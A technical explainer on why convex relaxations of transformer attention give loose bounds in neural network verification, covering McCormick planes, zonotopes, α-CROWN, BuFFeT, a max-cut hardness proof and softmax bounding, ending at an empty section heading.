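# Why convex relaxations of transformer attention are loose, and what that means for neural network verification

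## What a verifier proves, and how it encloses a transformer's output

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Testing cannot show this, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Most practical verifiers compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on those inputs, and then check that everything in it is acceptable. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the enclosure is often so large that the proof fails even though the network behaves correctly. Much of the excess comes from attention, the operation by which each word in a text draws on the others.

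### The margin and its worst case

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and classifies an input X₀ correctly. The *perturbation set* S contains all the inputs for which the user wants that classification to hold. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first robustness verifier for transformers, and its set-up is still typical. The classifier reads a sentence as a sequence of embeddings (one vector per word) and judges whether the sentiment is positive or negative. One or two embeddings may each move by a distance of at most ε, and the rest stay fixed. The distance may be the largest absolute change in any coordinate (ℓ∞), the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (ℓ1).

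For the correct class c and a rival class r, the *margin* is

m(X) = score of c on X − score of r on X

and the network is robust against r if m(X) stays above zero for every X in S. With more than two classes the same has to hold against each rival, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, put the condition on the smallest of the margins. Either way everything hangs on one number, the minimum of the margin over S. Call it m_min.

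This form covers most of the properties that researchers have studied. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that most of them are linear in the network's outputs. A linear function of the outputs can be merged into the network's last layer, so the network produces a single number whose sign decides whether the property holds. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses the same form for control systems. The task is to show that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine any nonlinear functions that the verifier supports.

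Finding m_min exactly is hard. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard even for a simple network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which returns max(y, 0). Shi and colleagues give this as their reason for computing a lower bound instead.

A *convex relaxation* gives a certificate, meaning a provable lower bound on m_min. It replaces each nonlinear operation with convex constraints that every true input-output pair satisfies, then minimises the margin over everything the constraints allow, which is a tractable problem. The allowed set contains the reachable set, meaning the values the network actually produces for inputs in S. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the result does not exceed m_min.

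If the certificate is positive, so is m_min, and the property is proved. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive. The network may have a real counterexample in S, or the negative value may occur at a point that the constraints allow but the network never reaches. Such a method is *sound*, because it never proves a false property, and *incomplete*, because it sometimes returns "unknown" for a true one. Liu and colleagues call the result a false alarm when the violation exists only in the enclosure.

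A *complete* verifier gives a definite yes or no if it has enough time, usually through branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds the parts. In the worst case, that time grows exponentially. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) uses exact verification on transformers to search for the largest radius at which the prediction holds. With an incomplete verifier, one tests different values of ε to find the largest it can certify, and reports that as the certified radius. The true robust radius may be much larger.

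### Three enclosures on one small network

How loose an enclosure is depends on which dependencies between quantities it keeps. A network with two inputs is enough to see this. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(y₁) and h₂ = ReLU(y₂)

m = ½ + h₁ + h₂ − x₁.

The pair of sums comes from an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The ReLUs and the direct path that carries x₁ to the output are additions to that example. Since ReLU(y) = y/2 + |y|/2, the margin simplifies to ½ + |y₁|/2 + |y₂|/2, which equals ½ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The margin therefore ranges from exactly 0.5 to exactly 1.5, so the property holds and a good verifier should prove it.

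**Intervals.** Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Here y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], and the margin lies between ½ + 0 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and ½ + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.5, which makes the verdict "unknown". To reach −0.5, the network would need both ReLUs at zero while x₁ equals 1, but x₁ = 1 forces h₁ + h₂ = 2. The intervals don't record this relationship. They also lose the relationship between y₁ and y₂ before any ReLU is applied. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add y₁ and y₂ and get [−4, 4] from intervals, although the sum is 2x₁ and stays in [−2, 2].

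**Zonotopes.** A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each free to range over [−1, 1]. Put x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Then y₁ = e₁ + e₂ and y₂ = e₁ − e₂, with no loss at all, because affine operations only rearrange coefficients. The ReLU is where the trouble starts. On [−2, 2] its graph lies between the parallel lines y/2 and y/2 + 1, so the usual construction follows the middle line and adds a fresh symbol for the uncertainty:

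h₁ = ½ + (e₁ + e₂)/2 + e₃/2

h₂ = ½ + (e₁ − e₂)/2 + e₄/2.

When we add these and subtract x₁ = e₁, the e₁ and e₂ terms cancel, leaving m = 1.5 + e₃/2 + e₄/2. This lies in [0.5, 2.5], which proves the property.

**Linear bounds.** Linear bound propagation, whose standard form goes by the name CROWN, encloses every operation between two linear functions and composes them. For a ReLU whose input lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the two lines are

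αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is itself linear there and the relaxation costs nothing.

The composition runs backwards from the output, and its name is back-substitution. Begin with m = ½ + h₁ + h₂ − x₁. For a lower bound, replace each h that has a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each h with a negative coefficient by its upper line. Both coefficients here are positive, so m ≥ ½ + α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ − x₁. Next replace y₁ and y₂ by their definitions and collect terms:

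m ≥ ½ + (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

The verifier substitutes numbers for the inputs only at this last step. The smallest value of the right-hand side on the box is ½ − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|. This step also takes little computation in general, because the minimum of a linear function on a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times a norm of its coefficients (for an ℓ∞ ball, the sum of their absolute values). Because the verifier collects terms before taking any minimum, contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

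Whether they cancel depends on the slopes. Shi and colleagues use a fixed rule that keeps each lower line close to the ReLU by setting its slope to 0 if u < |l| and to 1 otherwise. In this network l = −2 and u = 2, so both slopes are 1 and the certificate is −0.5, no better than the interval result. Setting both slopes to 0, or one to 0 and the other to 1, also gives −0.5. Setting both to ½ gives a certificate of 0.5, which is exact.

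### What α-CROWN optimises

α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats these slopes as free parameters and improves them by gradient steps. For a lower bound it seeks the maximum over α of the minimum over x. (The paper's own display prints a minimum over α, which would pick out the loosest bound.) Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the search can stop at any moment and the certificate is still sound.

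The best slopes depend on the quantity being bounded. For example, the true minimum of h₁ + h₂ alone, without the direct path, is 0. Slopes of 0 give exactly this bound, as do plain intervals, but the zonotope above gives −1 because its slope of ½ was fixed before the quantity was chosen. A zonotope therefore doesn't always give a tighter bound than an interval.

| Enclosure | Dependencies it keeps | Bounds on m | Outcome |
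|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | −0.5 to 5.5 | unknown |
| Linear bounds, slopes 0 or 1 | linear dependence on the inputs | −0.5 to 2.5 | unknown |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | linear dependence on the inputs | 0.5 to 2.5 | proved |
| Zonotope | shared symbols | 0.5 to 2.5 | proved |
| True range | all | 0.5 to 1.5 | holds |

In deeper networks, α also affects the input ranges of later ReLUs. The verifier needs the range [l, u] of each ReLU's input to set its lines, and finds it by running back-substitution from that hidden neuron as if it were an output. Better slopes narrow these ranges, which improves the lines in later layers. With the ranges held fixed, α can at best match the linear programme in which each ReLU output satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and the upper line. Xu and colleagues optimise the ranges together with the output bound, so their bounds can be tighter than the linear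 programme's. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes plain CROWN and its close relative DeepPoly as fast but loose, and adds that more running time does not improve their bounds.

No choice of α improves the upper bounds in the table, where every method except the exact one overshoots by at least 1. In the formula m = ½ + |y₁|/2 + |y₂|/2, each of the last two terms can reach 1, but they cannot do so together, because y₁ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes y₂ = 0. A method that encloses one ReLU at a time adds the two separate maxima and gets 2, although the joint maximum is 1. The convex hull of both ReLUs taken together would give the exact answer, since a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. The looseness here therefore comes from relaxing the operations separately, not from convexity itself.

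### What a transformer block computes

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block takes one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) and returns one vector per token. Below, z_1 to z_n are the incoming vectors. The equations follow the encoder layer in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), with the nonlinear steps marked.

| Step | Formula | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | q_i = Q z_i, k_i = K z_i, v_i = V z_i | yes |
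| Attention scores | s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d | **no**: product of two perturbed vectors |
| Attention weights | p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)) | **no**: exponential and division |
| Head output | o_i = p_i1 v_1 + … + p_in v_n | **no**: perturbed weight times perturbed value |
| Output matrix | a_i = W [outputs of all heads at i, stacked] | yes |
| Residual connection | z_i + a_i | yes |
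| Layer normalisation | subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | **no**: the division |
| Feedforward part | affine map, ReLU, affine map | **no**: the ReLU |

Q, K and V are matrices fixed by training, and d is the dimension of the keys. The *attention score* s_ij measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. The softmax in the third row turns the scores of token i into positive *attention weights* that add up to one, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights. A layer has several heads, each of which takes the same input but has its own matrices. The output matrix W multiplies their stacked outputs, which is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of W and adding the results. The feedforward part works on each token separately, and is followed by a second residual connection and normalisation.

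### What attention adds to the ReLU problem

Verifiers had handled feedforward layers for years before anyone tried the rest of the transformer. A ReLU takes one number and returns one number, so its relaxation is a region in the plane that depends only on the input's range and the slope chosen for a bounding line. Attention differs in two ways, which Shi and colleagues named cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency.

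Cross-nonlinearity means that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the perturbed input. In an ordinary layer, a fixed matrix multiplies a perturbed vector, so the result is still linear in the perturbation. In an attention score, the query and the key both vary with the input, and in the head output, the weight and the value both do. The graph of a product is a saddle, which curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. It is neither convex nor concave, so a verifier has to enclose it between planes above and below. A single score adds up d such products, and the block computes a score for every pair of tokens. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) uses CROWN and DeepPoly for self-attention because these products are hard to encode as a convex optimisation problem. Those methods require one linear upper bound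 and one linear lower bound for each neuron, whatever the operation.

Positions depend on each other through the softmax and the weighted sum. Raising one score lowers every other weight in the row, because the weights add up to one. Perturbing a single word therefore changes the output at every position. The verifier of Shi and colleagues builds the softmax from smaller operations and gives each its own linear bounds: an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal, and one more product.

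The dependency across positions also costs time. Full back-substitution through attention needs coefficient matrices for every pair of positions, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues therefore carry the bounds forwards through the attention layers, as linear functions of the perturbed embeddings alone, and use back-substitution everywhere else. Forward propagation on its own is looser, since it works with the absolute values of the weights and leaves little room for cancellation. They measured the trade-off on reduced models trained on Yelp reviews, with one perturbed word and Euclidean distance:

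| Procedure | Average certified radius | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 |

On a one-layer model for the sentiment dataset SST, again with one perturbed word and Euclidean distance, the combined method certified an average radius of 0.454, against 0.00027 for intervals. To estimate how much larger the radius could be, Shi and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the predicted label. The average distance to that word was 0.658, so the certified radius was 69 per cent of it; on Yelp the figure was 48 per cent. Each average is over only ten test sentences. The comparison also doesn't establish how loose the bound is, because the search tries only real words, while the certificate covers every point within the radius, and a point that isn't a word may change the label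 at a shorter distance.

The models in that comparison were easier to verify than standard transformers because Shi and colleagues had removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which reduced accuracy only slightly. With the division restored, the 48 per cent on Yelp dropped to about 0.1 per cent. The standard deviation is the square root of an average of squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is zero when the number's range crosses zero. If that happens in many coordinates, the verifier has to allow for division by a very small number.

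*Are Transformers More Robust?* describes a later verifier that uses noise symbols, as a zonotope does, and adds the constraint that the attention weights sum to one. The field is still small. Bollig writes that researchers have addressed transformer verification only sparingly, and Liu and colleagues still treat the 2020 method as the state of the art to improve on.

Attention has a similar overshoot to the toy network's. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), any relaxation that bounds one operation at a time, including linear bound propagation whatever the slopes, adds up separate maxima for the second-order parts of the function (what remains after the best linear description), while the exact quantity is one coupled maximum. α-CROWN can tune the lines around each operation, but it cannot restore a coupling between operations that the relaxation has dropped.

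## Bounding the products of queries and keys

The attention score is the first quantity in an attention layer that a verifier cannot propagate exactly. It contains products xy, where x is a query coordinate and y is a key coordinate. Earlier steps give the ranges l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, and the verifier needs one plane below xy and another above it on this box.

### The McCormick planes

The differences x − l, u − x, y − l′ and u′ − y are nonnegative on the box, so the product of any two of them is also nonnegative. Multiplying each difference in x by each difference in y, then moving xy to one side, gives four planes that bound xy, known in the optimisation literature as the McCormick planes.

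| Starting point | Resulting plane |
|---|---|
| (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ L₁ = l′x + ly − ll′ |
| (u − x)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ L₂ = u′x + uy − uu′ |
| (x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ U₁ = u′x + ly − lu′ |
| (u − x)(y − l′) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ U₂ = l′x + uy − ul′ |

The derivation also gives the exact error of L₁, which is xy − L₁ = (x − l)(y − l′). L₁ therefore touches the surface along the edges x = l and y = l′. Its error is largest at the opposite corner, (u, u′), where it equals ww′, the product of the widths w = u − l and w′ = u′ − l′. L₂ touches the surface along the other two edges and has the same largest error, at the corner (l, l′).

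A verifier that kept both lower planes could use whichever is higher at each point. Its error would then be ww′ times the smaller of st and (1 − s)(1 − t), where s = (x − l)/w and t = (y − l′)/w′ both run from 0 to 1 across the box. The two products are equal on the line s + t = 1, where they are at most ¼, and the smaller is below ¼ everywhere else. The largest error is therefore ww′/4, at the centre of the box. By symmetry, the same holds for the upper planes.

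No convex function that stays below xy on the box can exceed the larger of L₁ and L₂ at any point. The line s + t = 1 cuts the box into two triangles. L₁ equals xy at the corners of one triangle, and L₂ equals xy at the corners of the other. If a convex function is no higher than xy at the corners of a triangle, then inside the triangle it cannot rise above the plane through those corner values. The four planes therefore describe the convex hull of the graph of a single product.

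A score adds up d products and divides by √d, so its error is at most the sum of the ww′ terms divided by 4√d. If every query and key coordinate has the same width w, this bound is √d·w²/4. With d = 64 and w = 0.5, the score can be off by 0.5 on each side, or by 2 if the verifier keeps only one plane per side. An error of 2 is serious because raising one score by 2 multiplies the ratio of its attention weight to any other weight in the row by e², about 7.4.

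The relaxation error of a product shrinks with the square of the widths of its factors' ranges, and it is zero if either factor is fixed. When only one word of a sentence is perturbed, the only score in the first attention layer with any product error is therefore that word's score with itself. Every other score has a fixed query or key, so it is linear in the perturbation.

The coordinates of the query and the key are all linear functions of the same embeddings, so they don't all vary independently. If they did, adding up the convex hulls of the separate products would give the convex hull of the whole score.

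### One plane against an interval

The extreme case of such dependence is x = y, with both on [−1, 1]. The product is then x², whose true range is [0, 1]. On this box L₁ is −x − y − 1, which becomes −2x − 1 and falls to −3 at x = 1. L₂ is x + y − 1, which becomes 2x − 1 and falls to −3 at x = −1. The larger of the two is 2|x| − 1, which has a minimum of −1 at x = 0. Their average is −1 for every x.

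| Method | Lower bound on x² |
|---|---|
| L₁ alone | −3 |
| L₂ alone | −3 |
| L₁ and L₂ together | −1 |
| Average of L₁ and L₂ | −1 |
| Interval multiplication | −1 |
| True minimum | 0 |

Shi and colleagues use L₁ as the lower bound and U₁ as the upper bound for every product, so their method gives the −3. Interval multiplication gives a tighter lower bound of −1, even though it keeps no dependence. It takes the smallest of the four products at the corners of the box, which is the exact minimum when x and y are independent. L₁ matches xy at three of those corners, but at (1, 1) it is −3 while the product is 1, and a verifier that minimizes L₁ ends up at that corner. L₁ also has a minimum of −3 when x and y are independent, so the correlation doesn't cause the looseness.

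How loose the bound from a single plane is depends on the signs of the two ranges. If both ranges are positive, L₁ has its minimum at (l, l′), where it touches the surface, so its bound is exact. If both are negative, L₂ gives the exact bound and L₁ gives one that is too low by the full ww′. Query and key coordinates whose ranges cross zero fall between these cases, and neither plane is reliably better for them.

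The correlation tightens the linear upper bound. U₁ = x − y + 1 can reach 3 on the whole box, but when x = y it is exactly 1. Shi and colleagues' planes therefore enclose x² in [−3, 1], while intervals give [−1, 1]. When x = −y, the correlation tightens the lower bound instead. A verifier that handled x² as a square could use 0 as its lower bound, as Shi and colleagues do for the squares in layer normalisation. The score of a token with itself is a quadratic function of a single embedding, but the product rule treats its factors as two separate variables.

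Shi and colleagues chose L₁ and U₁ because they minimise the mean gap, the average distance between plane and surface over the box. But according to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the appendix to the 2020 paper already shows that L₂ and U₂ achieve the same mean gap, ww′/4.

### Multiplying two zonotopes

A zonotope verifier writes both factors in the same symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

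x = x₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ and y = y₀ + b₁e₁ + … + bₙeₙ.

The product has a constant part x₀y₀, a linear part in which eᵢ has the coefficient x₀bᵢ + y₀aᵢ, and a quadratic part that sums aᵢbⱼeᵢeⱼ over all pairs. A zonotope can represent the constant and linear parts exactly but not the quadratic part, so the verifier computes a range for the quadratic part and represents that range by its midpoint and one new symbol.

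The crudest range is plus or minus (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)(|b₁| + … + |bₙ|), the product of the two half-widths, which is again ww′/4. The result lies between two parallel planes, one the average of L₁ and L₂ and the other the average of U₁ and U₂. For x = y = e₁, these planes give [−1, 1], so the zonotope avoids the −3.

A more careful rule uses the fact that eᵢ² lies in [0, 1] and merges eᵢeⱼ with eⱼeᵢ before taking a range. It gives the exact range [0, 1] for x = y = e₁, but its range can be too wide with two symbols. If x = y = e₁ + e₂, the product is (e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂, which ranges over [0, 4]. The careful rule bounds the three terms separately and gives [−2, 4], while the crude rule gives [−4, 4].

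The relaxation also loses precision even when the range is exact, because the verifier treats the new symbol as independent of the old ones. After replacing x² with ½ + e₂/2, the verifier computes x² − x as ½ + e₂/2 − e₁ and gets a minimum of −1, whereas the true minimum is −¼.

Zonotopes have an advantage in bounding whole scores because the verifier can add the quadratic parts of all d products before taking a range, so coefficients from different coordinates may cancel. For example, if the query is (e₁, e₁) and the key is (e₂, −e₂), the dot product is always zero, and the verifier finds this by adding first. A verifier that bounds each product separately gets no lower bound better than −2, even with both McCormick planes. However, the number of symbol pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols, and every nonlinear operation adds new symbols.

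Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, the zonotope verifier for transformers, in 2021. Huang and colleagues judge that its certificates are no better than those of Shi and colleagues, but that it is notably more efficient. Both 2026 refinements use the 2020 planes as their baseline.

### Planes that adapt to the property

Taking the higher of L₁ and L₂ at each point would give the tightest bound the two planes allow, but the result is not itself a plane. Liu and colleagues point out that carrying every combination through the network would take exponentially many planes, and so exponential time. In practice, the verifier has to choose a single plane for each product.

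Huang and colleagues argue that the mean gap is the wrong criterion for choosing planes. Whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the input where the true margin is smallest, and a plane that is tight on average may be loose there. Because that input isn't known in advance, they give each plane adjustable parameters and tune them to raise the certified margin, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its ReLU bounds.

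Their first construction goes through a curved bound. Let m and m′ be the midpoints of the two ranges, and h and h′ the half-widths. The function

xy + (h′/2h)(x − m)² + (h/2h′)(y − m′)² − hh′

is a lower bound on xy over the box. The added squares are just large enough to cancel the downward curvature of the saddle, which makes the function convex. Huang and colleagues prove that it has the smallest mean gap of any convex quadratic lower bound, ⅔hh′, where a McCormick plane has hh′. Since the function is convex, its tangent plane at any point stays below it and hence below xy. The point of tangency is what the verifier adjusts. An analogous concave function gives the upper planes.

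The second, simpler construction uses a weighted average of L₁ and L₂, which is also a valid lower plane. Because the mean gap is linear in the plane, all these averages have the same mean gap. A parameter α sets the weights, from −1 for L₁ alone to 1 for L₂ alone. At α = 0 the plane is the even average, which is also the tangent to the quadratic at the centre of the box.

| Lower bound on xy | Largest error | Mean error |
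|---|---|---|
| One McCormick plane | ww′ | ww′/4 |
| Even average of L₁ and L₂ | ww′/2 | ww′/4 |
| Convex quadratic | ww′/4 | ww′/6 |
| L₁ and L₂ together | ww′/4 | ww′/12 |

On its own box, no plane tangent to the quadratic gives a tighter bound than the best interpolated plane. For a point of tangency (x₀, y₀), let σ = (x₀ − m)/h + (y₀ − m′)/h′. Expanding the formulas shows that if σ lies between −1 and 1, the tangent plane is parallel to the interpolated plane with α = σ and lies σ²hh′/2 below it. If σ is outside that range, L₁ or L₂ is at least as high as the tangent plane everywhere on the box.

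Huang and colleagues tune the parameters by gradient descent on the certified bound, passing each parameter through a sigmoid to keep it within its limits. The interpolated version starts at α ≈ −0.96, which gives planes very close to those of Shi and colleagues.

The tests of both versions used the same kind of model as the 2020 paper, with one to three layers, four heads, and hidden sizes of 256 and 512, trained on Yelp or SST. Each test perturbed one word in a correctly classified sentence. Each dataset supplied 20 sentences, which gave 60 cases for Yelp and 50 for SST. The average certified radii for Euclidean distance were as follows:

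| Model | Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

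The interpolated planes have the best average for every model and every norm, as the algebra suggests, and the tangent planes sometimes do worse than the baseline. But the gains are modest, ranging across all three norms from about 0.3 per cent (SST, one layer, ℓ1) to about 10 per cent (Yelp, one layer, ℓ1). For a three-layer network at a fixed radius, the tuned methods took up to 100 seconds per case, and the baseline took up to 21.

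The paper's introduction claims a much larger benefit, that the approach verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot. The results section makes a weaker claim, that the method does better than the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases, and the radii are consistent with this weaker claim.

In a separate test at a fixed Euclidean radius of 0.3, Huang and colleagues measured the width of the certified ranges after each of the six dot-product steps in a three-layer model. The tuned planes gave narrower ranges, and their advantage increased with depth.

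### The same planes by way of a ReLU

Liu and colleagues start from the pair of planes itself. Their method, BuFFeT, rests on the identity

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

If L₂ is the lower plane, the ReLU is zero and L₁ remains. If L₂ is higher, the ReLU adds exactly the difference. For the upper side, min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). The only nonlinear part left is a ReLU, for which verifiers have many relaxations. Both formulas need only a lower line for it, α times its input with α between 0 and 1. Substituting that line gives

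xy ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂,

and the same weights on U₁ and U₂ for the upper bound. These are the interpolated planes of Huang and colleagues again, with α on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Setting α = 0 everywhere recovers the method of Shi and colleagues.

BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, reuses the fixed rule for ReLU slopes, which picks 0 or 1 depending on whether the input range extends further above or below zero. If the range of L₂ − L₁ comes from the same box that defines the planes, it is always [−ww′, ww′], a tie that the rule as printed doesn't resolve. The published results differ from the baseline's, so the implementation presumably breaks the tie somehow or uses tighter ranges.

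The optimising version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every α with Adam, a standard gradient method, and stops as soon as the certified margin is positive. In one example that Liu and colleagues plot, the baseline's margin is negative and o-BuFFeT's becomes positive after about 800 steps. In another, o-BuFFeT starts from random values of α, proves the property after about 100 steps, and overtakes the baseline's margin after about 600.

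Liu and colleagues tested deeper models than Huang and colleagues did. On each dataset, they trained transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and a hidden size of 512. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model with twelve heads. All the standard models leave out the division in layer normalisation. They ran 140 tasks on each of the ten models, perturbing one word within an ℓ1 ball in each task.

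With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as the baseline's on SST and slightly larger on Yelp. With six layers, the best results were 1.8 times the baseline's radius for r-BuFFeT and 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. The best result on TinyBERT was about 2.7 times the baseline's. The planes o-BuFFeT searches over include the baseline's, but gradient search can miss the best α, so o-BuFFeT still did worse than the baseline on one task only.

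The results depend on depth because, in the first layer, only the perturbed word's score with itself multiplies a query and a key that both vary. A better plane can therefore improve almost none of the scores there, though it can still somewhat improve the products of attention weights and values. From the second layer onwards every position varies, as Huang and colleagues note, so every score needs a relaxation.

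The average time to find the largest radius on SST, in seconds, shows the cost of tuning:

| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

A smaller test gives some idea of how much of the looseness comes from the products. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the better planes from o-BuFFeT raised the certified margin by an average of 0.46 per cent. A tighter softmax bound raised it by 1.18 per cent, more than twice as much, and the two together raised it by 1.61 per cent. The percentages are small partly because the certified margin includes the model's margin on the unperturbed sentence, which no relaxation changes.

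### A limit on every fast method

Better planes cannot remove all the looseness, and neither can any other efficient method in general, unless P = NP. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves that deciding whether an attention head's output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a single head with two tokens and constant values. Each token varies in its own box, and one of them supplies the query.

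The proof is a reduction from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The reduction encodes this problem in a single attention score.

1. Build a matrix G with one column for each vertex and two rows for each edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, one row has +1 in column i and −1 in column j, and the other row has the signs reversed.
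2. Describe a division of the graph by a vector v that has +1 for each vertex in one group and −1 for each vertex in the other. Each of the two rows for an edge, multiplied by v, gives 2 or −2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Choose a second vector r, with one sign per row, that makes all these numbers positive. Then r·Gv is four times the number of edges cut. For a triangle, where the best division cuts two edges, the maximum is 8.
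4. Let r be the varying part of the query token and v that of the other token, and choose the head's matrices so that the score between the two is r·Gv.
5. Fix the values so that the output rises with this score. For instance, give the second token the value 1, the query token the value 0, and the query token's score with itself a constant.

The boxes also contain vectors with entries between −1 and 1, but these don't raise the maximum score. The score is linear in r when v is fixed and linear in v when r is fixed, so some pair of corners attains the maximum. Finding the largest output of the head therefore means finding the maximum cut. The softmax adds no difficulty here because the output increases with the score, so the hardness comes entirely from the product of a varying query and a varying key.

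Approximating the maximum is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute, for every such head, an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. This holds even when the score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, which changes the ratio of the two attention weights by a factor of between about 3 and 7.4. The proof gets scores of that size by dividing the score by an estimate of its maximum, which a semidefinite programme can compute to within a factor of 1.785. An upper bound within 1/200 of the range would then approximate the maximum cut to better than a factor of 16/17, which Håstad showed to be NP-hard.

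Several common cases fall outside both theorems. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and a verifier can compute a head's exact worst case in polynomial time for boxes, zonotopes and ellipsoids. It can also do so when the query varies, if each token comes from an explicit list, such as the synonyms of a word, because it can solve a fixed-query problem for each candidate query.

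Balls also differ from boxes because they have no corners in which to encode a cut. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with constant values, the largest score is the product of the matrix's largest singular value and the two radii, which is easy to compute. The complexity for balls with more keys or varying values is still open.

The theorems assume that all the tokens move within a box, which does not match the one-word perturbations in the experiments above. In the first layer, only one token moves. In later layers all the tokens move, but the set they cover is the image of the input region under the earlier layers, which is not a box. The theorems also concern the worst possible head, so trained heads may be easier to bound.

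## Bounding the softmax

Bounding the query-key products gives the verifier an interval for every attention score. The verifier must then bound the softmax weights computed from those scores. This step can matter more than bounding the products, as it did in the three-layer test by Liu and colleagues.

One small case is enough to compare the methods. In this case, a token attends to three keys, and their scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ can each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. When the scores are equal, every weight is ⅓.

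### Four operations in place of one

Shi and colleagues compute a weight in four steps (exponential, sum, reciprocal and product), and all but the sum need relaxation. The last step multiplies one exponential by the reciprocal of the sum, and it loses precision because e^s₁ appears in both factors. In the three-key case, e^s₁ lies between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum lies between 1.10 and 8.15. Intervals alone would allow a quotient anywhere from 0.05 to 2.46, although no weight exceeds 1. Linear bounds keep part of the link between the two factors, but the planes that enclose the product must still hold for every pair of values in the two factors' ranges.

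Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, the paper that introduced DeepT, avoid this product by dividing the numerator out:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁) + e^(s₃ − s₁)).

Each score difference lies in [−2, 2], and the weight p₁ falls when either difference rises. The weight therefore lies between 1/(1 + 2e²) ≈ 0.063 and 1/(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.787, and these bounds are exact for a single weight.

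A linear verifier needs more than two constant bounds on the weight, because it has to express the weight as a function of the scores. The exponential is convex, so its chord lies above it between the endpoints and any tangent lies below it. On [−2, 2], the chord is 3.76 at zero, where the exponential is 1. On a range ten times narrower, the chord is only 1.02 there. The tangent has to stay nonnegative over the whole range, since the exponential is never negative. On [−2, 2], the point of tangency must therefore be at or below −1, so the tangent reaches at most 1.47 at the upper end, while the exponential reaches 7.39.

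Adding the exponentials introduces no new error, but the errors in their bounds carry over to the sum. The verifier now bounds the sum to [1, 15.8], although its true minimum is 1.27. It then bounds the reciprocal between another chord and tangent over this wider range. When the scores are equal, the resulting linear bounds place the weight between 0.117 and 0.907. This upper bound is looser than the constant bound of 0.787, which holds for all scores in the box.

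### Restoring the sum of the weights

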